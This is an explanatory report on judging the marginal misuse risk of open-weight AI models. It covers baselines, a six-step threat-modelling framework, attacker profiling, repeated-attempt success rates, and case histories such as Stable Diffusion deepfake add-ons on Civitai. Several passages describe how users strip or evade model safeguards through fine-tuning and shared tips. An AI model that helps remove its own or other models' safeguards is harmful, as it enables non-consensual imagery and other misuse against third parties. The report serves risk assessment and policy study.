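# Named threats and stated uncertainty in judging the marginal risk of open-weight AI models

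## What does a marginal-risk assessment ask the assessor to state?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, or trained parameters, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they determine what it produces for a given input. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-4 private and let people use the model only through its own products or a programming interface, while Meta published the weights of Llama 2. People often call models like Llama 2 "open source", but most of their developers hold back the training data and training code, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) prefer the narrower term "open-weight" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

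The difference matters most when someone misuses a model. If criminals start using a closed model to write scam emails, its developer can suspend their accounts, change the model or withdraw it. Once the weights are public, the developer usually cannot see the misuse, because the model runs on other people's machines. Users can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on new examples) and then share the altered copy. Nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded, even if a hosting site deletes its own. A 2024 report on open-weight models by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that leaves no single party in control of distribution.

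Release is irreversible in the sense that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot undo the release. Some practical control may remain over large models, because they more often run in commercial datacentres, and NTIA treats size as a factor in how well legal takedown requests work. This control is of little use for a model small enough to run on a laptop.

The framework this report examines came out of a dispute over how much open-weight models should worry governments. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that told NTIA to report on the models' benefits and risks. The same month, MIT researchers published a study of what a malicious user might learn from such models about making pandemic-causing pathogens, and concluded that stopping the spread of weights was necessary to prevent mass harm. They had not compared what the models offered with what was already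 on the internet. RAND, a US research institute, and OpenAI then ran studies that made this comparison, and neither found that participants with a language model did statistically significantly better than those with the internet alone. This account comes from Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which treats the MIT study as a cautionary tale. The later results do not establish that the models gave no help, but they did mean that the MIT finding alone could not justify a near-ban.

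*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step framework to stop researchers talking past each other in this way. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build applications.) The paper's 25 authors came from universities, civil society groups and companies, including Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open-weight models.

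### Risk compared with what?

The framework centres on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond a stated baseline:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk under the baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond a baseline, and it can be very large. The baseline is whatever the assessor compares the release with. Kapoor and colleagues mention closed models and existing technology, such as web search, as possible baselines. NTIA adds the open-weight models already in circulation, and counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from all three.

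The assessed marginal risk of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model from August 2025, depends on the baseline. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained a version of it to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and compared its test scores with those of other models. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, so on that comparison the release added nothing to the most that AI could do. Compared with existing open-weight models, it may have added a little capability in biology. A comparison with a person who has only a search engine would need an experiment with human participants, and might give a third answer.

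For the o3 comparison, the team used a version of o3 that did not refuse harmful requests, as a stand-in for the most an attacker could get out of the public version by tricking it. If o3's safeguards mostly hold, attackers get less from it than those scores suggest, and gpt-oss adds more. An assessor who writes "compared with closed models" therefore also needs to state whether the baseline includes those models' safeguards.

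Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that a model's absolute risk is very hard to quantify, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, but that a comparison can still be meaningful. Other industries also compare risks. For example, European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

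The assessor still has to state the size of the difference in absolute terms, because a percentage increase is almost useless for judging harm without a baseline figure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) offers the analogy that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out one way to get a baseline figure. It first estimates the risk in a world without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and only then adds the models.

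Most of the argument about baselines concerns time. Suppose that ten successive open-weight releases each raise the yearly chance of some attack by half a percentage point. An assessor who always uses the previous release as the baseline reports half a point every time. The chance has risen by five points since before the first release, but no single assessment includes that total. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this worry in general terms. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for instance one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. According to the paper, developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

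*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparison with the previous open-weight release as a basis for approving the next one, calling it "a slippery slope". That seems right as a rule for approval, but the post-AI baseline is still useful for estimating what withholding a particular model would change. If an equally capable model is already on thousands of hard drives, withholding this one may change little. The pre-AI baseline is used to estimate how much danger AI has brought in total. A government deciding whether to strengthen its defences needs that total, even when a developer can defend a release using the post-AI baseline. NTIA, which uses existing open-weight models as one of its baselines, adds that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

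### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their framework from threat modelling, a computer security practice in which analysts work out who might attack a system, how, and which defences they would face. The assessor considers one misuse vector, or kind of deliberate harmful use, at a time. One example is spear-phishing, in which a scammer sends a message tailored to a particular victim.

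1. Threat identification. The assessor names the misuse vector, says who might attempt it and with what resources, and describes how they would carry it out. A lone scammer and a state intelligence service would go about spear-phishing differently.
2. Existing risk. How much of this harm does society already face without open-weight models? Scammers wrote phishing emails by hand long before language models could.
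3. Existing defences. The assessor lists what already stands in the way, both technical and legal. For phishing this includes the filters that email providers run and the warnings an operating system gives about a malicious download.
4. Evidence of marginal risk. Given the existing risk and defences, what does the release add? If a filter catches a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it, the addition may be small.
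5. Ease of defence. Defenders react, so the assessor estimates how easily they could strengthen old defences or build new ones. Open-weight models may themselves help, for example by powering better detectors.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions. The assessor states what the analysis takes for granted and what remains unknown, such as how fast models will improve, how cheap they will be to run, and how quickly attackers will adapt.

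The same steps can lead to different answers. When Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases, they judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities but considerable for digitally altered sexual images of people who had not consented to them. People had already used Photoshop to make such images for years, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques. Open-weight image models added the ability to fine-tune for a specific person, after which someone with no particular skill could make the pictures. Many of these models run on an iPhone or a MacBook. Developers of closed image models can enforce guardrails against such use, but users of open-weight models can easily get around them. Kapoor and colleagues could also cite real incidents, something they could do for few other kinds of misuse at the time.

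They then checked seven earlier studies against the six steps, one for each of seven misuse vectors: spear-phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. They found the risk analysis incomplete, though not necessarily wrong, in six of the seven. For example, a study might establish that a model can write a convincing scam email but not consider filters, in which case it cannot, on its own, show that releasing the model makes society less safe.

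That result is not evidence of safety, because an incomplete case for danger leaves the size of the danger open. Stanford HAI warns in its article that evidence of minimal marginal risk today does not settle what may happen as the underlying assumptions change. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as unclear how much risk open-weight models will pose compared with closed ones, and cites the 2024 framework on this point.

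### What the framework leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the six steps do not settle whether to release a model. The steps estimate the added misuse risk but provide no way to weigh it against the benefits of releasing the model or the harms of withholding it. Those benefits are a large part of their case for openness. Researchers can study a model's internals, hospitals can run one without sending patient data to an outside company, and small firms can build on models they could not afford to train. Two developers could agree on an entire assessment and still decide differently because one values these benefits more.

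The second, more fundamental limit is that the framework does not account for unknown unknowns, which Kapoor and colleagues define as "risks that we have no prior understanding of". It covers known risks, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The procedure begins by naming a threat, and every later step depends on that threat, so a harm that nobody has thought of never gets a baseline, a list of defences or an estimate.

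Their third limit is that an assessment can identify an opportunity to reduce harm, but other people have to act on it. For example, to reduce the harm from non-consensual sexual images, developers of open-weight models would need to work with social media companies and with sites such as CivitAI, where people share customised image models, and someone other than the assessor would have to bring them together.

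The framework is even narrower than this list suggests, because it covers only intentional misuse. A footnote excludes scenarios in which AI systems take over, and the framework also leaves out accidents. Tse and colleagues include accidents in their framework for open-weight models, and give the example of a well-meaning user who fine-tunes a model on ordinary data and unknowingly weakens its safeguards. An assessor could complete the misuse framework's six steps without addressing that risk.

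NTIA also raises a problem of timing. Researchers mostly study models that have already been released. Their results provide a baseline for the next release but cannot measure in advance what it will add, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model might arrive only after its release. The developer can still restrict access to a closed model at that point, but cannot undo the release of open weights.

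Much of the assessment depends on the first step, naming the threat, and the last, stating the uncertainty. The assessor has to decide how precisely to describe a threat so that others can test it, where to account for harms that fit no description, and what to do about abilities that users discover after downloading the weights. Kapoor and colleagues require a statement of uncertainty but do not prescribe its form or say how much uncertainty should be enough to stop a release.

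## What makes a threat specific enough to assess?

In the first of the six steps, the assessor states the misuse vector, how someone would carry it out, who that person or group might be, and what resources they have. The later steps depend on all four. The vector determines which existing harm to count, and the method determines which defences the attacker would meet. A scam email, unlike a scam phone call, has to get past a spam filter. The attacker's skills and resources determine how much they could already do without the model, and therefore how much the model could add.

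Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies and found that six identified the threat clearly. A study of spear-phishing, for example, described low-skilled scammers who plan a campaign themselves and use a language model to write the emails. The seventh, on cybersecurity, discussed malware (software written to damage, spy on or take over a computer) only "in very broad terms" and identified no clear attackers.

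### "Cybersecurity risk" is several risks

According to Kapoor and colleagues, researchers who discuss the cybersecurity risks of open-weight models "often club together different threats". Their worked example covers only automated vulnerability discovery, the use of software to find flaws that an attacker could exploit. They say malware needs a separate analysis.

Vulnerability discovery and malware differ at almost every later step. Attackers have long had automated ways to find flaws, such as fuzzing tools, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it. Defenders can run the same tools on their own code and repair the flaws first. The low-risk judgement for vulnerability discovery rests partly on this, and on an assumption that defenders will keep better access to the best tools. That judgement can't be applied to malware, where an assessor would need to know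 how much malicious code people already write and share, whether antivirus software would catch code written by a model, and whether writing the code is the hard part of an attack.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, divide the category much further. They model nine scenarios, each with its own type of attacker, target and method. The attackers range from hobbyists to the most capable state hackers. The target is worth stating separately, because a criminal group that can extort a small firm may get nowhere against a large one. For each scenario they estimate:

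expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success per attempt × damage per success

A model could raise any of the four factors. It might bring in new scammers without making any of them more convincing, or help an existing gang choose richer victims.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. It rose most for phishing by hobbyists. The estimated risk was lower with AI for espionage by top state hackers and for ransomware (locking a victim's files and demanding payment) against large firms. The team attributes this partly to AI tools hindering skilled attackers and partly to a quirk of the estimation method. Most of the estimates came from language models simulating experts. Nine human experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, and expected much larger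 increases than the simulated experts did.

Murray and colleagues call the numbers illustrative, and they are not a sound basis for a release decision. The more interesting finding is that AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. This is a reason to check scenarios separately, but it is weak evidence about how they actually differ because it rests on the same simulated estimates.

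### Describing the attacker

Of the four parts of step one, developers are vaguest about the actor and the actor's resources. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's capstone from Tsinghua University, proposes a standard way to describe both. It covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and describes an attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers.

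| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Writes prompts in an existing product | Achieves things the field thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant about, say, biology or hacking | Has intuitive mastery and can innovate |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a tiny cluster does everything | An institution of 100 or more people |
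| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available equipment and software | Large, permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Zhang bases the money tiers on what past attackers spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 fell in the two lowest tiers, below $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin. The time tiers are based on how long terrorists planned and how long hackers stayed inside a network before anyone noticed. Zhang acknowledges that these are different phases of an attack, so the tiers are only roughly comparable between fields.

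The attributes separate attackers that a phrase like "moderately capable" would lump together. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiology researcher who works alone, has very little money but can use a university laboratory, and has been planning for months. Another is a group of five criminals with good AI skills and some money, who know little about their target and want a quick payoff. The researcher already has the scientific knowledge and might want help with planning, so a suitable test would give planning tasks to experts. The criminals need the model to fill gaps in their knowledge, so the tester would check whether it speeds up their research on a target.

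The researcher example also contains a slip. Zhang describes someone who has barely gone beyond consumer AI products, but assigns the code for the second technical tier, which is for people who run models themselves. A reader can catch this mismatch because the tiers are defined, which is an argument for defining them. The mismatch also suggests that two assessors might rate the same attacker differently. Zhang checks the taxonomy against a published list of quality criteria, but does not report a trial with several assessors.

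For open-weight models, the technical tier needs particular care, because a novice who cannot remove the safeguards only needs to find a copy whose safeguards someone else has removed.

### Writing the profile down first

Zhang compares an attacker profile to the pre-analysis plan that researchers file before a randomised trial in medicine or economics. The plan sets out what they will measure and how they will analyse it, so that they cannot quietly switch to whichever outcome looks best once they know the results. A developer could similarly switch attackers, for example by running a test, finding that skilled users got a lot of help, and then presenting the test as evidence about novices. Outsiders could spot the change if the profile were dated and publicly recorded. Zhang proposes that an independent body check the profiles and keep them in a registry, with dangerous details removed.

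The comparison is limited because filing a plan stops researchers from changing the question later but does not ensure that the question is good.

Current practice falls far short of this. Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies of the twelve frontier developers that had published one by 21 April 2026. Magic, which builds AI for programming, was among the most specific. Its policy describes a "talented Computer Science undergrad level malicious actor" who spends three months and $1 million of computing on attacking critical infrastructure. Google DeepMind's policy mentions "low to medium resourced actors" when discussing weapons, and the Emirati company G42 writes of "even a determined actor". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe attackers for either kind of threat.

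A tester could design an experiment around the undergraduate Magic describes. A tester given "low to medium resourced" would have to guess the budget, and two companies could guess differently while appearing to measure the same risk. Zhang cites a precedent from finance. Six agencies that rate companies on their environmental and social conduct chose different things to measure, and the correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71.

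Zhang also finds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not published descriptions of the attackers they worry about. They may have internal descriptions that the survey could not have captured, but outsiders have no stated assumptions to check.

### One test, two attackers

The choice of attacker can reverse the conclusion from a single test result. Suppose that a developer runs a hacking test on a model before releasing it. The model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden file, and each attempt has a 2% chance of success. (The figures in this example are invented.) If p is the chance of success in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

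1 − (1 − p)^k

Here 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k attempts fail. The formula assumes the attempts are independent, meaning the result of one does not change the odds of the next.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 86.7% |

A novice with a week might manage five attempts, while a funded team with a year could make a hundred. A developer could accurately report that the model usually fails or that it usually succeeds, depending on whether the threat they had in mind was the novice or the team.

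That is only the success rate with the model, and marginal risk depends on the difference from the baseline. Suppose the novice had no chance alone, so the whole 9.6% is uplift, and the team's own specialists had a 95% chance of succeeding over the year without the model. If the model's attempts are independent of theirs, adding it raises the team's chance to about 99.3%, a gain of just over four percentage points. The novice's gain is larger, even though the model's attempts succeed far more often when the team uses it. So an assessor cannot test only the strongest attacker and assume that everyone else's uplift is smaller. The total risk also depends on how many novices and teams there are, and on how much damage each would do.

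### When attempts are not independent

The independence assumption can fail badly. If the model always breaks into the same two of the developer's hundred practice networks and never into the others, its average success rate is again 2%, but a hundred attempts at each network would still breach only those two. In real attacks, a failed attempt might also alert the defenders and lower the odds that the next one succeeds, or teach the attacker something that raises them.

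A single attempt at each task cannot distinguish a model that always fails from one that occasionally succeeds. The hacking benchmark in *RangeFactory* (2026) gives each model one run of at most an hour for each combination of practice network and test condition. This is a reasonable way to compare models with few runs, but a poor estimate of what a team could do with a model in a year. The benchmark also counts a refusal as a failure, although anyone with an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing.

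In the UK AI Security Institute study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested how models perform with far larger budgets of tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. On a set of 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens per run. On a set of difficult medical conversations, a much larger budget than usual added only about 0.3 points. An assessor therefore cannot apply the same correction for well-funded attackers to every test. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of budgets, since results at large budgets are informative about well-resourced attackers and results at small budgets about people with few resources.

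They also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that each had a tenth of the budget. With the ten shorter runs, success rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Because the budget was split between the runs, this comparison does not directly test the formula above, but it indicates that the value of repeated attempts varies a lot between tasks.

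An attacker also has to recognise a success. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added about 25 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and about 9 when they were not. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether a break-in worked, but someone following a model's instructions for a biological weapon may need laboratory work to find out, and each attempt could use up materials and take weeks. An attacker may therefore be able to make a hundred attempts at a hacking puzzle but not at growing a pathogen.

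A sensible scoring rule can hide rare successes. In part of their analysis, McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five runs, to exclude lucky one-offs. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task in each run, the task would meet that standard in about 0.4% of five-run tests. But an attacker with a hundred independent runs would probably succeed at least once, which may be all they need.

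Higher spending also affects attack and defence differently. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that models solved more of the hacking tasks in Cybench, a widely used benchmark, as spending per task rose, though the gains were uneven. On a test of defensive investigation, higher spending did not reliably help, because the extra searches often came after the model had missed the key clue. An assessor who assumes a larger budget for the attacker should not also assume that defenders can offset this by spending more on the same kind of tool.

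### What precision buys, and what it costs

A claim about risk is specific enough to assess if evidence could show it to be wrong. "This model increases cyber risk" is too vague because it is compatible with almost any evidence. A testable version would be that the model lets five criminals with $50,000 break into a small firm's network within a week, which they could not do without it.

Testers can also use the description to decide what to test. OpenAI's safety policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for evaluations that approximate what the expected attacker could get out of the model, including by fine-tuning it if OpenAI plans to release the weights. Testing the ordinary chat version would be a poor measure of what an attacker could do by retraining the model.

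Detail also helps defenders. For sexual images made without consent, Kapoor and colleagues conclude that stopping the spread of general image models is not feasible, but they think authorities and platforms can act against models customised for this purpose and against distribution of the images. An assessor who wrote only "harmful images" might focus only on the general models.

A precise profile can still be wrong. Past attackers' budgets and timetables are a guide to what attacks required before AI, and AI may change those requirements. Zhang includes tiers of under a day and under a week partly for this reason. Murray and colleagues favoured historically common scenarios when choosing their nine, and removed combinations they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. That choice fits the record so far, but if AI does help unskilled people attack well-defended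 targets, the hobbyist scenario is one of the first an assessor would want to examine.

Open weights make a wrong threat profile harder to correct because they remain available after the week the profile gives the novice. The novice can try again next year with more money or a better version of the model. A low result for one profile also applies only to that profile. Similarly, a release rule based on named scenarios, such as Meta's, covers only those scenarios, and harms that nobody has listed are a separate problem.

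Assessors can reduce the problem by using several profiles, or by giving ranges instead of single values. Zhang allows both, so a profile might cover anyone with up to a month. Murray and colleagues have a useful rule for limiting detail. They divide a stage of an attack into specific techniques only if that is essential to the scenario and if, for example, AI ability has to be measured differently for each technique. When they do not know how an attacker would proceed, as with state hackers, they keep the description general to avoid speculation. By that standard, the specification should include the attacker's budget and deadline, because they change the test, but not a guess about which of several routes a state agency would take into a network.

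## Does asking for named threats leave out new kinds of harm?

A developer could work through all seven misuse vectors, find little marginal risk in any of them, and release a model that people then use for some eighth purpose. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their framework does not cover unknown unknowns. A critic can build a stronger objection on that admission:

1. The assessor estimates risk only for threats that someone has named.
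2. Some harms come from uses that people invent after the release, and nobody can name those in advance.
3. A reassuring assessment therefore understates the risk.
4. It understates the risk more for open-weight models, because more people can adapt them and no developer limits what they try.

The objection draws support from NTIA's *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, a chapter of the agency's 2024 report. NTIA argues that new effects come from how a technology interacts with people and institutions, and that human creativity drives many of them. Testing can measure a model's technical abilities but "cannot anticipate the many ways that a model might be used". Openness lets more people be creative with a model, so NTIA expects it to lead to more new uses, good and bad.

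The more people adapt a model, the more likely it is that at least one of them will devise a harmful use that nobody listed. Suppose each person independently has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, a figure invented for illustration. The chance that at least one of them does is then about 0.1% with a thousand people and about 63% with a million. One person may be enough, because that person can share the result with everyone else.

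But NTIA's point is about technical tests, and assessors can name a threat without one. They can read the history of fraud, or ask who might want to hurt whom and what would help them do it. Whether anyone could have named a given harm in advance needs to be checked case by case.

"Understates" is also too strong. People invent defences as well as attacks, so the unlisted uses might lower the risk overall. It follows only that a reassuring assessment leaves part of the risk unmeasured. NTIA declines to say whether open-weight models pose more marginal risks than benefits.

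### Three ways to miss a harm

An assessor can miss a harm because nobody has thought of it yet. NTIA gives the example of the World Wide Web, whose early champions expected it to bring people together and did not foresee that it could also make them lonely. Loneliness doesn't fit well in a misuse framework, since nobody uses the web to cause it, but a deliberate misuse could be just as unexpected.

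An assessor can also name the right harm but overlook some of the people who could cause it. Deepfakes are realistic fake images or videos of real people. NTIA calls them a problem when a foreign agent uses them to disrupt an American election, and a bigger problem when high school children everywhere can make fake videos of their classmates. An assessor who considered only the foreign agent would study election security and overlook the harm in schools.

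An assessor might dismiss a worry as too vague because the person raising it cannot yet say who would cause the harm or how. Kapoor and colleagues do not recommend this, but requiring specifics in the first step makes the mistake tempting.

The only harms that step one cannot cover are those nobody has thought of. An assessor can guard against naming the wrong actor by writing several profiles, and can record a vague worry under uncertainties in step six. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how often past surprises were harms that nobody had thought of.

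### What people expected from Stable Diffusion

On 22 August 2022, the London start-up Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into images. Enough time has passed to compare what people expected of it with what happened.

People had named the most obvious harm before Stable Diffusion's public release. On 18 August, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported concern about fake images of public figures, and noted that the model lacked the filters OpenAI used in DALL-E 2, its closed image generator. The weights had already leaked to the message board 4chan, where users made pornographic fakes of celebrities on 17 August, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*. Two days after the public release, Reddit banned three forums devoted to sexual images made with the model, according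 to the technology blog Waxy.

CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, a fact sheet from the university group that helped build the model, also lists misuses. One entry is impersonating people without their consent. The next is sexual content "without consent of the people who might see it", which covers the viewer's consent but not that of the person in the picture. No entry covers sexual images of a real person who has not agreed to them. The list was taken from the card for DALL-E Mini, another image generator, with a note that it applied in the same way. The card also includes a warning that the model might not draw faces properly, a weakness that users could reduce by training it further.

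At least one journalist anticipated the further training. In a column that the Taipei Times (2022) carried six days after the release, Parmy Olson explained in a footnote that someone with a large collection of photographs of Donald Trump could retrain the model to make more accurate fakes of him, "or anyone else". In the main text, she predicted misinformation campaigns, online scams "or something else entirely".

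Later in 2022, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew described tools that could fine-tune the model on only three to five images of a person. They called the failure to prevent misuse foreseeable. They also complained that political attention went to deepfakes as misinformation, while police told victims of sexual deepfakes to "go offline". Gupta (2022), in *Unstable Diffusion*, described users who traded tips on avoiding the safety controls and on saving their models in case someone shut down their chat server.

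In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) measured how much this grew by counting the add-on models that Civitai users had tagged "Celebrity". Most were small files trained on pictures of one person. Anyone can load such a file alongside a compatible base model, such as Stable Diffusion, and make new pictures of that person. The first appeared in November 2022, the month Civitai opened. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, with almost 15 million downloads. Some makers reported using as few as 20 pictures, and according to one tutorial, a consumer computer could produce results in 15 minutes. The team also hand-labelled about 2,000 models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face and found that 96% depicted women.

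"Celebrity" was a loose label. Makers had tagged more than 1,000 of these models with Instagram, and one of the women depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the models, an average of more than 5,000 downloads per uploader. Olson had described one person with a large collection of photographs retraining the model, but on Civitai a few thousand people did the training and everyone else only had to download the result.

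The download counts don't show how many people made sexual images. Makers tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" and almost none "nude", but Civitai prohibits suggestive depictions of real people, so makers had a reason to hide that a model was meant for sexual images.

This record only weakly supports the claim that nobody can name such harms in advance. People had named sexual fakes before the release, and they named retraining within a week of it. Of the three failures, naming the wrong actor fits this case best. Much of the early concern was about celebrities and political deception, but much of the harm came from individuals with no political aim, some of whom targeted fairly obscure women. Not everyone made that mistake. The Decoder reported a warning from the AI artist Denis Shiryaev that anyone with a single photo online was at risk. The early warnings described here did not mention a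 public library of ready-made models, which was a new method for a known harm.

Stability AI also did not dismiss the harm for being vague. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, told Olson that 99% of users would have good intentions, that a rise in fake images was inevitable, and that people would learn to distrust pictures. Sifted quotes him telling critics that "a percentage of people are simply unpleasant and weird". Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* left ethical and legal use to the user and noted that people could readily adjust the safety filter. Mostaque seems to have known roughly what some users would do and thought open access was worth it, so a longer list of threats would probably not have changed his mind.

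The release of Flux is a clearer example. Black Forest Labs published this open-weight image model in August 2024, six months after Kapoor and colleagues had judged the marginal risk of non-consensual sexual images to be considerable. They had also correctly identified who makes such images, describing individuals and online groups who depict "people they know as well as public figures". Anyone assessing Flux could have read their paper and looked at Civitai. Uploads of celebrity models jumped in the month Flux came out, and by December 44% of the Flux add-ons that Hawkins and colleagues tracked on Civitai depicted real people.

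### The 2024 list and later misuse

The seven vectors that Kapoor and colleagues took from earlier research in 2024 still describe fairly well what people do with AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) and *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describe several cases from the following two years. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) summarises more cases from the second. The Decoder reported on people who asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes, and OODA Loop reported on a spam program called AkiraBot.

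| Misuse | Closest vector on the 2024 list | Failure, if any |
|---|---|---|
| Add-on image models of real people | Non-consensual intimate images | Wrong actor in 2022, none by 2024 |
| Smear campaign against Japan's prime minister | Disinformation | None |
| Help with phishing and malware | Spear-phishing, cyberattacks | None |
| Requests for poison and bioweapon recipes | Biological weapons | None, though ordinary poisons fall outside the vector |
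| Romance scams and fake law firms | Spear-phishing, a poor fit | None of the three: an old fraud missing from the list |
| Spam on about 80,000 websites | No close match | None of the three: a known misuse missing from the list |

The romance scams show how matching a harm to a similar named threat can mislead. In the schemes OpenAI described, scammers found victims through text messages, social media advertisements and replies to posts about golf. An assessor who filed this under spear-phishing would count email filters as a defence, although the scammers had not used email to make contact. The threat specification would give the wrong method, even though the harm is old and the actors are familiar.

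AkiraBot used an OpenAI model to write unique messages promoting dubious search-ranking services to small businesses. Nothing on the list covers commercial spam. But OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) had already reported spam promoting dubious medical products, so an assessor in 2024 could have added commercial spam to the list.

That 2022 post contains the best evidence of real surprises. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political influence operations. It then stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. It had not anticipated some of these, and others were more common than it had expected. Besides the medical spam, they included role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of the model's answers because it thought propagandists would want long articles. In a pilot study, the caps made little difference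 to rule-breaking, and OpenAI came to think that short posts might be the greater danger. OpenAI does not say how many of the surprises were entirely new to it. Misjudging how common a known misuse will be is a different error from the three above, and can matter as much.

Users also combine models. In 2025 OpenAI described an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. This harm is on the list of named threats and the actor is an expected one, but an assessor who tests one model at a time would miss what the models can do together. Gupta asked developers in 2022 to pay more attention to such combinations.

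None of these cases is clearly a harm that nobody had thought of. But the comparison is weak evidence because, apart from the image models, every case in the table involves a closed model whose provider can see what its users ask for. Developers of open-weight models usually cannot, so outsiders learn about misuse mainly when people leave public traces, as they did on Civitai. Investigators also tend to find what they are looking for. Some reported harms, such as the violence that Gizmodo describes as reportedly linked to conversations with ChatGPT, fall outside the framework because they don't involve the kind of misuse it is meant to cover.

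### How far the replies go

Anyone can claim that any technology poses an unnamed threat. Closed models also have unforeseen uses, and a popular chatbot may have more users than any open-weight model. Microsoft told NTIA that unknown risks will emerge even when developers take all reasonable steps, and Hugging Face said that the risks of open-weight models are mostly similar to those of other software. If the possibility of an unknown harm were enough to stop one release, it would stop every release, so no one can use this objection to show that a particular model is too dangerous.

 

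The two kinds of release still differ in risk, because an unlisted harm can last longer after its discovery if the model is open-weight. AkiraBot ran for four months before OpenAI learned of it from the security firm SentinelOne, so closed models don't guarantee quick detection. But OpenAI could then revoke the spammers' account, whereas a spammer who runs an open-weight model has no such account to revoke.

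Keeping one model closed may only delay the arrival of a similar open one. Casper and colleagues knew of no clear case of anyone getting DALL-E 2 to produce particularly offensive images. But Stable Diffusion appeared less than five months after OpenAI published a paper describing DALL-E 2. Mostaque told Olson that the chaos "was coming anyway". Casper and colleagues agree that such generators were probably inevitable, but argue that they need not have come so soon, and that delay gives regulators and safety researchers time to prepare.

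Another reply is that a list of threats leaves out unknown benefits too. Mozilla made this point to NTIA, and the history of these models supports it. OpenAI found that customers used its early language models for tasks that had not been feasible before, such as summarising large amounts of written feedback. Casper and colleagues doubted that image generators had any fundamental social benefit beyond entertainment, and a reader replied that artists, game developers and interior designers would use them extensively. An assessor who allows for unknown harms but not for unknown benefits will be biased against release.

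Mistakes about the two unknowns are not equally easy to correct, though, because a release is permanent, while withholding a model mostly delays its benefits. This favours waiting when the wait is short and likely to reveal something. It is a poor argument for waiting indefinitely, because delay can cause some benefits to be lost. A patient whom a hospital's model might have helped this year may not be alive next year.

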